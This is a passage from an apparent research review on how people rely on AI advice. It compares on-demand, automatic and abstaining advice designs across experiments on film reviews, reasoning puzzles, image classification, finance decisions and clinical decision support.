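In the last of their three experiments, Lu and colleagues let people decide when to get a second opinion. The 336 participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with an AI's answer always on the screen. The AI was right on 15 of the reviews. About two-fifths of the participants had no access to second opinions, while the rest could click a button to see what another worker had answered. These other workers agreed with the AI on about 77% of reviews for some participants and on 30% for others.

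Only 34.0% of participants with high-agreement peers and 38.8% of those with low-agreement peers ever clicked to see a second opinion. Those who did requested one on somewhat under half of the reviews, so second opinions appeared on roughly 15% of all the reviews where they were available. They requested slightly more when the AI was wrong (51% compared with 47% with high-agreement peers, and 43% compared with 37% with low-agreement peers), but this difference could be due to chance, so participants showed little sign of knowing when the AI needed checking.

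Across all participants, offering second opinions on request was no better than showing them automatically. Under-reliance still rose significantly, the fall in over-reliance was no longer significant, and accuracy hardly changed. With high-agreement peers, under-reliance rose by 0.12 standard deviations when opinions were on request and by 0.14 when they were automatic, although people saw far fewer opinions when they had to request them.

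The more favourable result concerns only the people who asked. Lu and colleagues matched each of them with someone similar in age, education and other characteristics who had no access to second opinions. Among the 31 people who consulted high-agreement peers, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% for their matches. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, which implies that they rejected right advice about as often as their matches did, roughly one time in five. The 44 people who consulted low-agreement peers also over-relied less than their matches, but they rejected more right advice. This is unsurprising because peers who agreed with the AI on only 30% of these reviews can have been right on at most 55% of them.

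If under-reliance did not rise among people who consulted high-agreement peers, the rise in the group offered those peers must have come mostly from people who never clicked for a second opinion. They saw only the AI's answer and the button. The offer alone may have made them doubt the AI, or the groups may have differed by chance. A chance difference is more likely than the reported significance levels suggest, because the tests treated each person's 20 answers as if they came from 20 different people.

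Matching participants by background also doesn't remove the selection effect. People who request a second opinion are probably more careful than people of the same age and education who don't, and might have caught more of the AI's errors anyway. The median participant spent 186 seconds on the whole experiment, while the reviews came to at least 5,600 words. Reading them all in that time would require a speed of about 1,800 words a minute, so many participants can only have glanced at them. These participants may have followed the AI more to finish the task than because they judged its answer to be right.

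### A chatbot with randomly wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, randomised the quality of the advice, which avoids much of the problem. Their participants answered seven questions from a test of whether people override a tempting wrong answer. A typical question of this kind is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. Many people say 100 minutes, but the correct answer is 5 minutes.

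In the first of the three experiments, 121 people in a university laboratory worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short explanation either way. Participants could not know before asking which answer they would get.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot was right | Chatbot was wrong |
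|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed it after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Answered correctly, all questions | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The bottom row is the best evidence of the effect of access, because it includes everyone's answers, whether or not they asked the chatbot. Optional access to a chatbot that was right raised accuracy by 25 points. Access to one that was wrong lowered it by 14, even though people had to open a chat and type a question to get its advice.

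The figures for following advice cover only the questions on which people consulted the chatbot, and they overstate its influence because many people would have chosen the same wrong answer alone. If the 14-point loss came entirely from the 52.8% of questions where people asked, the chatbot turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27% of those consultations. People followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time, so in roughly two-thirds of the cases where they followed one, they would probably have been wrong without it.

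The same figures suggest that people did not ask for help where they most needed it. They must have been right on about 45% of the questions they answered without the chatbot, assuming that those who rejected its wrong answers found the right one. People who had no chatbot were almost exactly as accurate. If people had mainly asked about questions they would have got wrong, they should have done better on the rest. These questions are unusual because the wrong answer feels obviously right, so people may not have realized they needed help. If so, making it easier or harder to ask would do little to change that.

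Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The experiment shows that people often followed wrong answers, but it doesn't show how much they thought first. Someone could check the wrong answer that 100 machines need 100 minutes, find that it matches their intuition, and accept it. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers overall (77% compared with 65%), though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

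The third experiment shows more directly that money and feedback together can change how people use advice once they have it. All 450 participants could consult the chatbot on most questions. About half of them also earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. These participants were better at telling right advice from wrong. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected its wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%). Shaw and Nave combined the money with the feedback, so it's unclear how much each contributed, but larger rewards alone also reduced over-reliance in the maze and film experiments.

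In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question, and consulting the chatbot used up part of that time. They still consulted it on 49.9% of questions, compared with 53.9% for participants without a time limit, so the time pressure seems to have deterred few people.

In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. This conflicts with the idea that general beliefs affect only whether people ask for advice, although Shaw and Nave also measured trust after the task. People high in Need for Cognition asked less, the reverse of the earlier finding that people low in this trait rarely request AI help. This may be because people who enjoy thinking like to solve puzzles themselves but welcome help with other kinds of task. Scores on a short intelligence test had little to do with how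 often people asked but strongly predicted rejecting wrong answers.

### Inferring reliance when nobody has to ask

When advice is always on the screen, users don't request it and usually don't give an answer before seeing it, so researchers can't tell directly whether a user who agrees with the AI followed its advice or would have given the same answer anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* assumes that researchers know what people would have answered without the AI, which is hard to establish when advice is always shown. It also assumes that people consult the AI on every case, which doesn't hold when advice is optional.

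Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, developed a model that estimates the missing answer. Their participants sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle", and alternated between blocks with the AI's advice on the screen and blocks without it. Each picture appeared with advice for some people and without it for others. From the unaided blocks, the model estimates the chance $\theta$ that a given person would get a given picture right alone:

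$$\log\left(\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right) = s \times a - d$$

Here $a$ is the person's ability, $d$ is the picture's difficulty, and $s$ reflects how sharply the picture separates able people from less able ones.

The model then assumes that people form their own answer, keep it if the AI agrees, and switch to the AI's answer with probability $\alpha$ if it doesn't. When the AI is right, the chance of a right final answer is

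$$P = \theta + (1 - \theta)\,\alpha$$

Suppose people like Emma get a certain kind of picture right 60% of the time alone and 84% of the time with correct advice from the AI. The advice corrected 24 of the 40 percentage points they would have missed, so $\alpha$ is 24/40, or 0.6. They agree with the AI on 84% of these pictures but changed their answer on only 24%, so counting agreement would greatly overstate how much they relied on it.

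The model lets $\alpha$ vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's overall accuracy. Tejeda and colleagues estimated that people switched most often when they were unsure, the AI was confident and the AI was generally accurate. To test the method, they had another group answer before seeing the advice, so they could observe the switches directly, and found much the same pattern. Answering first did not clearly improve accuracy, which was similar in the two designs.

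People in these experiments used advice well. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers gave 132 people the same kind of task. Participants came close to the best possible combination of their own answers and the AI's, and those whose AI was less accurate than people on average still did better than the AI. The researchers point out that people are experts at recognising everyday objects and that participants learned the right answer after every picture. The people who asked an AI about obscure film details had neither that expertise nor that feedback.

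A model of this kind can't determine what happened before the final answer. If advice makes people look harder at the picture, they become more likely to get it right on their own than they were in the unaided blocks, and the model will count some of that improvement as reliance. The model also can't separate how often people look at the advice from how often they follow it once they have looked. Someone who looks at the AI's answer on half of the pictures and always follows it has the same $\alpha$ as someone who looks every time and follows it half the time. A request button would distinguish these two people, which matters because the first has to look more often, while the second may need to judge the advice better.

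An average value of $\alpha$ can also fail to describe any individual. Most of the event planners asked for advice every time, while most of the people judging film reviews never requested a second opinion. *Mix and Match* addresses this by treating decision-makers as a mixture of types, each with its own pattern of reliance, and inferring the types from a limited number of decisions. Researchers could use such a model to look for people who hardly use the advice on their screen, which an average would not reveal.

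## Time and mental effort when the user must ask or the system decides

Users who must ask for advice have to keep judging whether they need help while they work on the case. A system that decides when to help can relieve them of this, but it may interrupt someone who is doing well or leave someone else struggling. In the few experiments that measured mental effort, asking made little difference to how hard the work felt. The clearer effect was that asking took extra time, especially when people had to write out a request.

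### Who chooses the moment

In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the computer can start an action. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic trade-off. People who ask for help stay in control, but they have to notice that they need it and interrupt their work to get it. When the system starts the help, they skip both steps, but the system has to guess what they are trying to do and whether this is a good moment to help.

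The researchers tested a compromise in which the user sets a rule and the system applies it. They gave 66 people Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to clear a path for a red car. A third of the participants had no AI. Another third could click a button at any time to have the AI make a chosen number of moves. The rest set a timer before each puzzle, choosing how long they would have to be idle before the AI stepped in and how many moves it would then make. The AI always took the shortest route to the solution, so the experiment couldn't test over-reliance.

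Participants started each puzzle with $3, which fell by 1 cent every second and by 5 cents for every move the AI made. Their bonus was the average amount they had left. Each AI move took between half a second and a second, so its total cost was 5.5 to 6 cents, and buying one saved money only if the participant would have needed at least about six seconds to make the same progress alone. The hardest puzzle took at least 55 moves, so leaving it to the AI would have used up the $3 before the AI solved it.

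| | No AI | Button | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hurried people felt (NASA-TLX) | 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Idle time before the AI helped | – | 4.7 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| AI moves per puzzle, where people had help | – | 24.2 | 21.1 |
| How helpful and effective the AI seemed (out of 7) | – | 4.1 | 5.0 |

The button and the timer produced similar results. Participants had help on 77 of 110 puzzles with the button and on 75 of 109 with the timer. Compared with people without AI, neither group got further through the puzzles, and the timer group finished with significantly less money.

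Workload hardly differed either. The three groups differed significantly only in how hurried they felt, not in their ratings of mental demand or effort, and even on hurry no two groups clearly differed. Luo and colleagues suggest that the button took extra mental work because people had to monitor their own need for help, but the workload ratings don't support this. However, they planned the sample to detect only a large difference, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a modest one.

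The timer may not have saved people much of that work. They had to choose its settings before they saw the puzzle, and anyone who was stuck could get help by sitting still, which is effectively a request. People with the button also seemed to ask when they were stuck, since they typically paused longer before a request than before about 92% of their other actions. The main difference was that the timer made people wait another 2.6 seconds for help.

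People with the timer rated the AI as more helpful, but this difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got. The design could have affected both, so the adjusted result is hard to interpret. Preferences may depend on how someone works. Among the participants without AI, 10 of the 12 who planned their moves systematically said they would rather ask for help, while 5 of the 9 who used trial and error wanted help to appear after failed attempts.

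### Help for people who don't ask

Workload ratings can miss the biggest problem with on-demand help, because people who never realise they need help make no effort to get it. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, cite research finding that often fewer than 10% of online survey respondents used optional explanations of the questions. Many respondents had already misunderstood a question by the time they got help with it.

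Liu and colleagues built a system to detect signs of mental overload in 32 people answering general-knowledge questions. It measured the electrical conductance of their skin, which reflects arousal, and tracked hesitant mouse movements. When a score based on these signs passed a threshold, the system displayed a message offering help. People who accepted could select any part of the question, and a language model explained it. Users therefore didn't have to notice that they needed help, but they still had to decide whether to accept it and which part of the question to ask about.

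The threshold changed after every question. For example, if someone answered incorrectly without being offered help, the system became much more likely to offer it. If they turned down an offer and answered correctly, the system became less likely to offer help. Each participant also used a version that reversed these adjustments and one that made random adjustments. Help timed by the normal rule raised accuracy from 41% to 62%. The rule also reduced the rate at which the system missed a need for help, from 50.9% to 22.9%.

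Better timing may not be the only reason for this large gain in accuracy. The reversed version became less likely to offer help after an unaided mistake, so people who were struggling probably got less help as well as badly timed help. None of the versions had a help button, so the experiment also can't show that sensing overload works better than letting people ask. The system also adjusted its threshold based on whether each answer was right, which is easy to check in a quiz but usually impossible to check when someone is making a real decision.

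The researchers had predicted that well-timed help would also lower workload. In their abstract, they report better ratings for efficiency, dependability and benevolence, but no change in workload.

### The time it takes to write a request

Consulting a chatbot usually takes more effort than pressing a button, because the user has to write a prompt. Yu and colleagues ran three studies with 2,691 participants in all, and measured time and effort in the second. They gave 1,001 people short tasks such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. A random half worked alone, and the others used GPT-4o, which they had to prompt at least once per task. A sample of 600 people, about half of whom also did the tasks, predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take.

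| | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort (NASA-TLX, 1 to 7) | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort (NASA-TLX, 1 to 7) | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

The actual saving averaged 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance, and it varied widely between tasks. AI saved about 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review but added about 31 seconds to naming one Olympic medallist. On the easier half of the tasks, people took longer with AI (70.2 seconds) than without it (60.2 seconds).

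Prompting took 48.7 seconds on average, more than half of the total time with AI. Reading and using the reply took the other 37.6 seconds. If the reply had appeared without a prompt, AI would have saved about 56 seconds per task, almost exactly what people had predicted. They may have forgotten to count the time it takes to ask. The comparison is rough because the prompting time probably includes reading the task, which people would have to do anyway.

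Writing prompts took a lot of time but apparently not much mental effort. People who used AI reported less effort than people who worked alone, even though they had to prompt it at least once per task. People who copied and pasted the instructions spent 66.2 seconds on a task, compared with 102.0 for people who wrote their own prompts, but their effort ratings were not significantly lower.

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a related paper, has slightly different results. It covers 1,237 people, of whom 401 made predictions and 836 did the tasks. It includes no explanation of how its data relate to the larger project's, but the two datasets appear to be separate because the samples differ in size, some of the tasks are different, and people copied 18.5% of their prompts from the instructions, compared with 41% in the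 larger project. In the smaller study, copying reduced effort by 0.14 points but did not clearly save time. People chose whether to copy, so neither result isolates the effort of writing, but both suggest that it was small compared with the 0.6 points of effort that AI saved in each study.

In both studies, people expected AI to save far more time than it did. The larger study found that AI slowed people down on easy tasks, but the smaller one found no significant difference in time, so the evidence for a slowdown is not very strong. On harder tasks, AI saved about 26 seconds in the smaller study.

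Checking an AI's answer can take longer than asking for it. In one of the smaller study's tasks, people had to construct a logical argument with the same form as an example. They predicted that AI would save them more than two minutes, but it made them almost two minutes slower. GPT-4o tended to give long, technical answers, and people spent nearly two minutes more on the reply than on the prompt, so displaying the answer automatically would have helped them little.

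### Choosing AI when it saves no time

When people could choose whether to use AI, the long prompting time didn't deter many of them. In the first of the larger project's three studies, Yu and colleagues let 498 people decide for each task. They used AI on 47% of the tasks, although people asked beforehand had preferred it for only 33%. On easy tasks the figures were 38% and 20%. More than half asked the AI for another word for "enjoy", although almost nobody had predicted they would.

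Gray and Fu argued that people count a second spent remembering the same as a second spent looking or moving. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that people might instead accept a slower method if it feels easier. But their participants often said they had used AI because it was faster, so many may not have known it was slower. If people underestimate the time or effort needed to get advice, they will ask for it more often than they would with an accurate estimate.

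When people chose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone (2.11 compared with 1.99). Random assignment produced the opposite result. The reversal looks like another selection effect. People used AI more often on the harder tasks, and they may also have used it on tasks they personally found hard. A company that compared the workloads of employees who do and don't use AI could therefore conclude that AI makes work harder when it actually makes it easier.

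Using AI also made people more likely to choose it again. In the third study, 592 people did two easy tasks with the option of using AI. Those who had just been required to use it on two other tasks chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had just done two tasks alone. The people who had used AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Working alone beforehand did not reduce AI use compared with a group that had done no earlier tasks, so the difference seems to come from having used the AI. Yu and colleagues measured this within one session, so they can't say how long it lasts.

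### What haste does to the cost of an extra step

Extra seconds matter more when people are in a hurry. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to prescribe medicines for imaginary aliens by working through sets of logical rules. The best medicine earned full marks and a workable but inferior one earned half. The AI suggested the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Each suggestion came with a short explanation that people could check against the rules.

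In the second of two experiments, 316 people solved as many puzzles as they could in 20 minutes. Some saw two countdown clocks, one for the 20 minutes and one for a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Over-reliance here means following a wrong or inferior suggestion.

| | Average score | Time per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clock: no AI | 66% | 86 seconds | – |
| No clock: advice always shown | 77% | 76 seconds | 41% |
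| No clock: answer first | 79% | 79 seconds | 36% |
| Clock: no AI | 51% | 44 seconds | – |
| Clock: advice always shown | 74% | 41 seconds | 59% |
| Clock: answer first | 76% | 55 seconds | 44% |

Without time pressure, having to answer before seeing the advice added only about 3 seconds per puzzle, which could be due to chance. People who saw the advice from the start were probably working through most of the rules anyway. Under time pressure, answering first took 14 seconds longer than seeing the advice straight away, because people had to work through the puzzle themselves before they could save time by accepting the advice.

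Under time pressure, over-reliance on always-shown advice rose from 41% to 59%, which was significantly higher than in the answer-first design. Average scores remained similar in the two designs, but people who always saw the advice got through more puzzles. At the average speeds in the table, they would solve about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earn the equivalent of 22 full marks, while people in the answer-first design would solve about 22 and earn around 17. Without time pressure, people in either design would earn about 12.

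Which design is better under time pressure therefore depends on how serious a mistake would be. When cases are waiting and most mistakes are minor, people get more cases right with the faster design. But if a single wrong prescription could kill a patient, the slower design's lower rate of over-reliance may be worth the delay. The time pressure in this experiment was artificial, since nothing happened when the 60 seconds ran out.

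Swaroop and colleagues left on-demand advice for future research. Clicking a button takes much less time than solving a puzzle, so it would probably slow people down less than having to answer first. But such a quick step might also do little to prevent over-reliance, because a person in a hurry could request advice on every puzzle and accept it. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, a 30-second limit barely reduced how often people consulted the chatbot.

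Time pressure may also affect how people work after it ends. In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without a clock. After one block with a clock, people kept working quickly without it. This may be why over-reliance on always-shown advice did not differ significantly between the two kinds of block.

### Fitting the design to the person

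In these experiments, people who over-relied on the AI (followed its bad advice) more than average in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten as well. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, used this consistency to choose a design for each person. They inserted "probe questions", puzzles on which the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. In an experiment with 147 people, answers to two probes predicted with 92% accuracy whether someone belonged to the more over-reliant half.

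A second experiment tested this with 526 people. After two probes, the personalised system showed advice to likely over-reliers only when the AI was certain, and displayed it alongside the puzzle. Other people had to answer before seeing advice if the puzzle was easy and the AI was certain, and saw advice alongside all other puzzles. The researchers compared the personalised system with always showing advice, a random mix of designs, and a system that gave each group the design meant for the other.

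Compared with always showing advice, personalisation improved over-reliers' accuracy by about 6 percentage points and took them about the same time. The other participants were no more accurate and took about 7 seconds longer per puzzle. Across all participants, personalisation did not significantly improve accuracy.

The experiment's design also made the gain for over-reliers easier to achieve. It treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its advice was wrong, so the system could hide every wrong suggestion from them. If the whole gain came from the puzzles with wrong advice, about a fifth of the total, hiding that advice raised accuracy on them by about 30 points. A real AI is sometimes confident when it is wrong and unsure when it is right, so the system would hide some good advice and show some bad advice.

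In both experiments, over-reliers reported putting less effort into the task than other participants. They also felt they had less choice about doing it. This fits the idea that over-reliance comes from not thinking hard, but it doesn't show that making over-reliers work harder would help. Their accuracy was worst with the random mix of designs, which sometimes gave them no AI and sometimes made them answer first.

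The less over-reliant people responded quite differently to the mix, following only 18% of the wrong suggestions they saw in the second half of the session, compared with 41% for similar people with the personalised system. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people who experienced the mix learned to treat the advice as something to check. But the mix showed about half of its wrong suggestions only after people had answered, while the personalised system showed all of its wrong suggestions alongside the puzzle, which could account for some of the difference. The analysis was also exploratory, and the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. If obstacles did make people think here, they seem to have worked mainly on people who were already willing to make an effort, as Buçinca and colleagues feared.

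### When the AI stays silent

Hiding advice when the AI is unsure is a form of abstention. The system decides which cases to advise on, and the user can't ask for advice on the rest. This saves people the effort of checking advice on those cases, but they must decide them alone.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to AI abstention in an experiment on personal finance. The analysis covers 455 people who made eight decisions, such as which credit card to choose or how to manage a debt. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. All the decisions used an answer-first design.

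One group had an AI that advised on every decision. The other group learned that their AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial. On two of the middle four decisions, chosen at random, this AI displayed only "No advice available." On the last two decisions, both groups got advice that always recommended a good option different from the participant's first answer, so the researchers could measure how often people switched.

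| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described experts: accepted advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Self-described experts: mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Others: accepted advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Others: mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The "experts" were the 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly, not finance professionals. After experiencing abstention, they accepted more of the later advice, while other people accepted slightly less. The difference between the two effects was significant, but the fall among non-experts could be due to chance. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, not on how often their first answers were good.

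Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in experts' acceptance of advice rather than made them more receptive. When their first answer was one of the worse options, experts in both groups initially accepted the advice roughly 60% of the time, before any abstention. Later, acceptance fell to 41.4% with the AI that always advised and rose slightly to 67.2% with the one that had abstained. The experts who always got advice may have grown tired of it even though it was good. This analysis covers only 182 decisions, and the decline was not quite statistically significant.

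Wolczynski and colleagues argue that abstention worked by relieving experts of the burden of weighing the AI's advice against their own judgement. The lower burden ratings support this, but the researchers estimate that the lower burden accounted for only 2.3 points of the 15.1-percentage-point rise in acceptance. They also assumed in their model that any other effects of abstention were the same for experts and non-experts, so they could not test whether something else explained the difference between the two groups. Participants rated the burden at the end, after deciding whether to accept the advice, so accepting it may have made the task feel easier.

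The comparison may also make abstention look better than it is. On two of the middle decisions, the always-advising AI recommended the alternative good option whatever the participant had chosen, so it contradicted some people whose first answers were already good. That might annoy anyone who felt like an expert, although the researchers found no sign that experts who met more disagreement accepted less advice later. An AI that always advised but confirmed good answers might have been less of a burden.

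All of the advice in this experiment was good, so accepting more of it could not harm people, but it might if some of the advice were wrong. Noti and Chen had found that people rely more on advice when they see it less often. Swaroop and colleagues found the same effect for bad advice in the alien experiment without a clock. People who saw advice with only some of the puzzles followed wrong or inferior suggestions significantly more often than people who saw it with every puzzle. Wolczynski and colleagues found no evidence that abstention increased experts' confidence in the AI, but their experiment included no wrong advice, so they could not test whether experts also became less critical of it.

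## Evidence from clinical decision support

Clinical decision support systems compare a patient's details with medical knowledge to advise clinicians. They might remind a doctor that a vaccination is due or warn that two drugs interact. Researchers have tested them in controlled trials since the 1970s. Most of the tested systems apply clinical guidelines or expert opinion, so they are simpler than current AI, but their users are professionals treating real patients. The trials suggest that clinicians often go without advice they have to seek out, and ignore much of the advice that appears automatically.

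### Advice that clinicians had to seek

*Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 70 randomised trials with about 6,000 clinicians and 130,000 patients. The systems succeeded in 68% of trials. Those that gave advice automatically succeeded in 75% of trials, while those that clinicians had to seek out succeeded in none, a difference with a confidence interval of 37 to 84 percentage points. Kawamoto and colleagues concluded that an effective system must minimise the effort of getting advice and acting on it.

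A system succeeded if it produced a statistically and clinically significant improvement in clinical practice, which doesn't necessarily mean that patients got better. Garg, Adhikari and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance*, found that systems improved clinicians' performance in 64% of the trials that measured it, but patients' health in only 13%. Trials of this kind also tend to treat the system's recommendation as correct, so they can detect under-reliance, but following a bad recommendation would usually count as an improvement.

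Each trial randomly assigned clinicians or patients to a support system or to usual care, so the comparison between automatic and sought advice isn't randomised. The reviewers compared trials of automatic systems with trials of other systems, which differed in much more than how the advice arrived. For example, Garg and colleagues found that 76% of reminder systems improved clinicians' performance, compared with 40% of diagnostic systems. Reminders usually have to be automatic to be useful, whereas a doctor might open a diagnostic tool only for a puzzling case. Automatic advice could therefore look better partly because it is often used for easier tasks.

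The comparison also includes very few systems that clinicians had to seek out. Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013) report in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* that the 2005 review analysed 71 comparisons, of which 23 were failures. If 75% of the automatic systems succeeded and none of the others did, about 64 systems must have been automatic and only about seven not. Kawamoto and colleagues also tested 15 features at once, which makes chance findings likely with so few failures. Roshanov and colleagues calculate that a reliable test of 15 features would have needed 460 studies.

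### What other reviews found

A review by Garg and colleagues, published the same year, found a smaller difference. They counted a trial as a success if at least half of the measured outcomes improved significantly. By this standard, 73% of systems that automatically prompted users succeeded, compared with 47% of those that users had to activate. These percentages imply that the second group had roughly 34 systems, so the result is less fragile than one based on seven.

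Later reviews of trials comparing decision support with usual care disagree about automatic advice. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) cites two reviews that linked it to success and two that did not, one of them Roshanov and colleagues' analysis of 162 trials. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) measured the size of the improvement instead of counting successes. On average, decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. The improvement was 2.4 points larger when the advice appeared in full without a click, but the confidence interval runs from 3.5 points smaller to 8.2 points larger. Only 13 of the trials required a click, so the review could easily have missed an important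 difference.

Trials that compare the two designs directly are better evidence. Van de Velde and colleagues found three such trials that measured how often clinicians followed recommended practice. The median advantage of automatic advice was 22.2 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature in their review. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low, and they could not adjust the results for baseline differences between the groups.

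Automatic advice therefore probably gets clinicians to act on recommendations more often, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Lobach (2013), in *The road to effective clinical decision support*, concluded that researchers did not yet understand what makes these systems effective. Lobach had co-written the 2005 review that found the striking difference.

### The cost of automatic advice

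Making advice effortless to get doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) pooled 55 controlled studies, mostly from outpatient clinics in the US, in which clinicians were free to ignore the system. Clinicians used it on 34.2% of the occasions when they could have. In studies that counted single events, such as alerts, they responded to 26.1%. The 26.1% figure is only a rough guide to how often clinicians override alerts, because its confidence interval runs from 8.2% to 58.3% and clinicians had to open some of the systems themselves. Only about one in eight otherwise eligible studies reported use at all. Older research cited by Roshanov and colleagues found that clinicians overrode as many as 96% of alerts.

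The usual explanation for overrides is alert fatigue, in which clinicians get so many irrelevant, minor or repetitive alerts that they stop responding to them. Ignoring alerts can be sensible. Suppose a doctor gets 50 alerts a day, each takes 20 seconds to read and consider, and two of them would improve a patient's treatment. Reading them all takes almost 17 minutes, or more than eight minutes for each useful alert. A doctor who overrides 48 of the 50 could be making no mistakes, so a high override rate isn't a measure of under-reliance.

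Some designers have responded by making alerts harder to reject. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of an alert that appeared when a prescriber tried to combine warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that interacts with it. To continue, the prescriber had to confirm that the patient had a particular type of pneumonia or contact the pharmacist. Prescribers abandoned the order 57% of the time, compared with 13% when a pharmacist phoned to recommend stopping it. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had inappropriately delayed treatment for four patients.

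Requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding advice works in the opposite direction to cognitive forcing. It makes accepting the advice easier than rejecting it, so a busy doctor may accept it to avoid the extra work. Roshanov and colleagues found that systems with this requirement were much more likely to succeed, but their measure of success would not have shown whether clinicians were following bad advice. In the direct comparisons collected by Van de Velde and colleagues, requiring a response to the advice made little or no difference.

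### Querying a suspicious spot on a mammogram

Mammography provides a rare comparison in which asking for advice seems to have worked better than being shown it automatically. Computer-aided detection software marks places on a breast X-ray that might be cancer, traditionally as prompts to draw attention to anything the radiologist has overlooked. *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared these prompts with an interactive version that hid each mark until the reader queried that spot, then showed it with a score for how suspicious the spot was.

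Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases with each version. Screening had found at least one mass in 63 cases, missed a cancer in 17 and raised a false alarm in 20. The other 100 were normal. In the sessions with prompts, readers recorded their findings before and after the prompts appeared. The researchers scored how well readers located malignant masses while keeping false alarms low, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average score rose significantly, from 0.57 without help to 0.62 with the interactive version, but prompts had no effect.

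An earlier experiment, *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010), found a similar benefit with four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists. They read 120 cases, 40 of which contained a malignant mass that the original screening had missed. At low false-alarm rates, the interactive system raised the share of masses they found from 25.1% to 34.8%. Reading time hardly changed, at 84.7 seconds per case without the system and 85.9 with it.

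These results don't show that the effort of asking made readers think harder. The two versions helped with different problems, since a prompt can reveal a spot the reader has missed, while a query can only help to judge one the reader has already noticed. The interactive version also gave a score, and Hupse and colleagues suggested, in a passage quoted in Health Imaging's *Asking for help*, that both the queries and the score could help to find cancers earlier. The prompts came after readers had recorded their findings, when they may have been reluctant to change their minds. Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) also found, in *Clinically missed cancer*, that radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of prompts.

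The advantage of querying may not carry over to current AI, because a more accurate system would produce fewer false marks, which might make prompts worth more attention. Two later experiments tested newer AI with clinicians, but neither compared queries with prompts. One varied when the advice appeared, and the other compared always-visible advice with no advice.

### AI findings before or after a first reading

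In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists with a median of nine years' experience. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI, a set of eight neural networks, gave a confidence score for each finding and flagged those with a score of at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this information from the start. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis, then clicked a button to see the AI's findings and could revise their own. The researchers used the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the correct answers.

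| | AI alone | AI shown at once | AI shown after first reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | – | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | – | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | – | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | – | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the AI seemed useful | – | 36% | 17% |

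Showing people the AI's findings right away made them agree with it more often, whether it was right or wrong, so overall accuracy was almost the same. Only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so someone who reported nothing would have been about 93% accurate.

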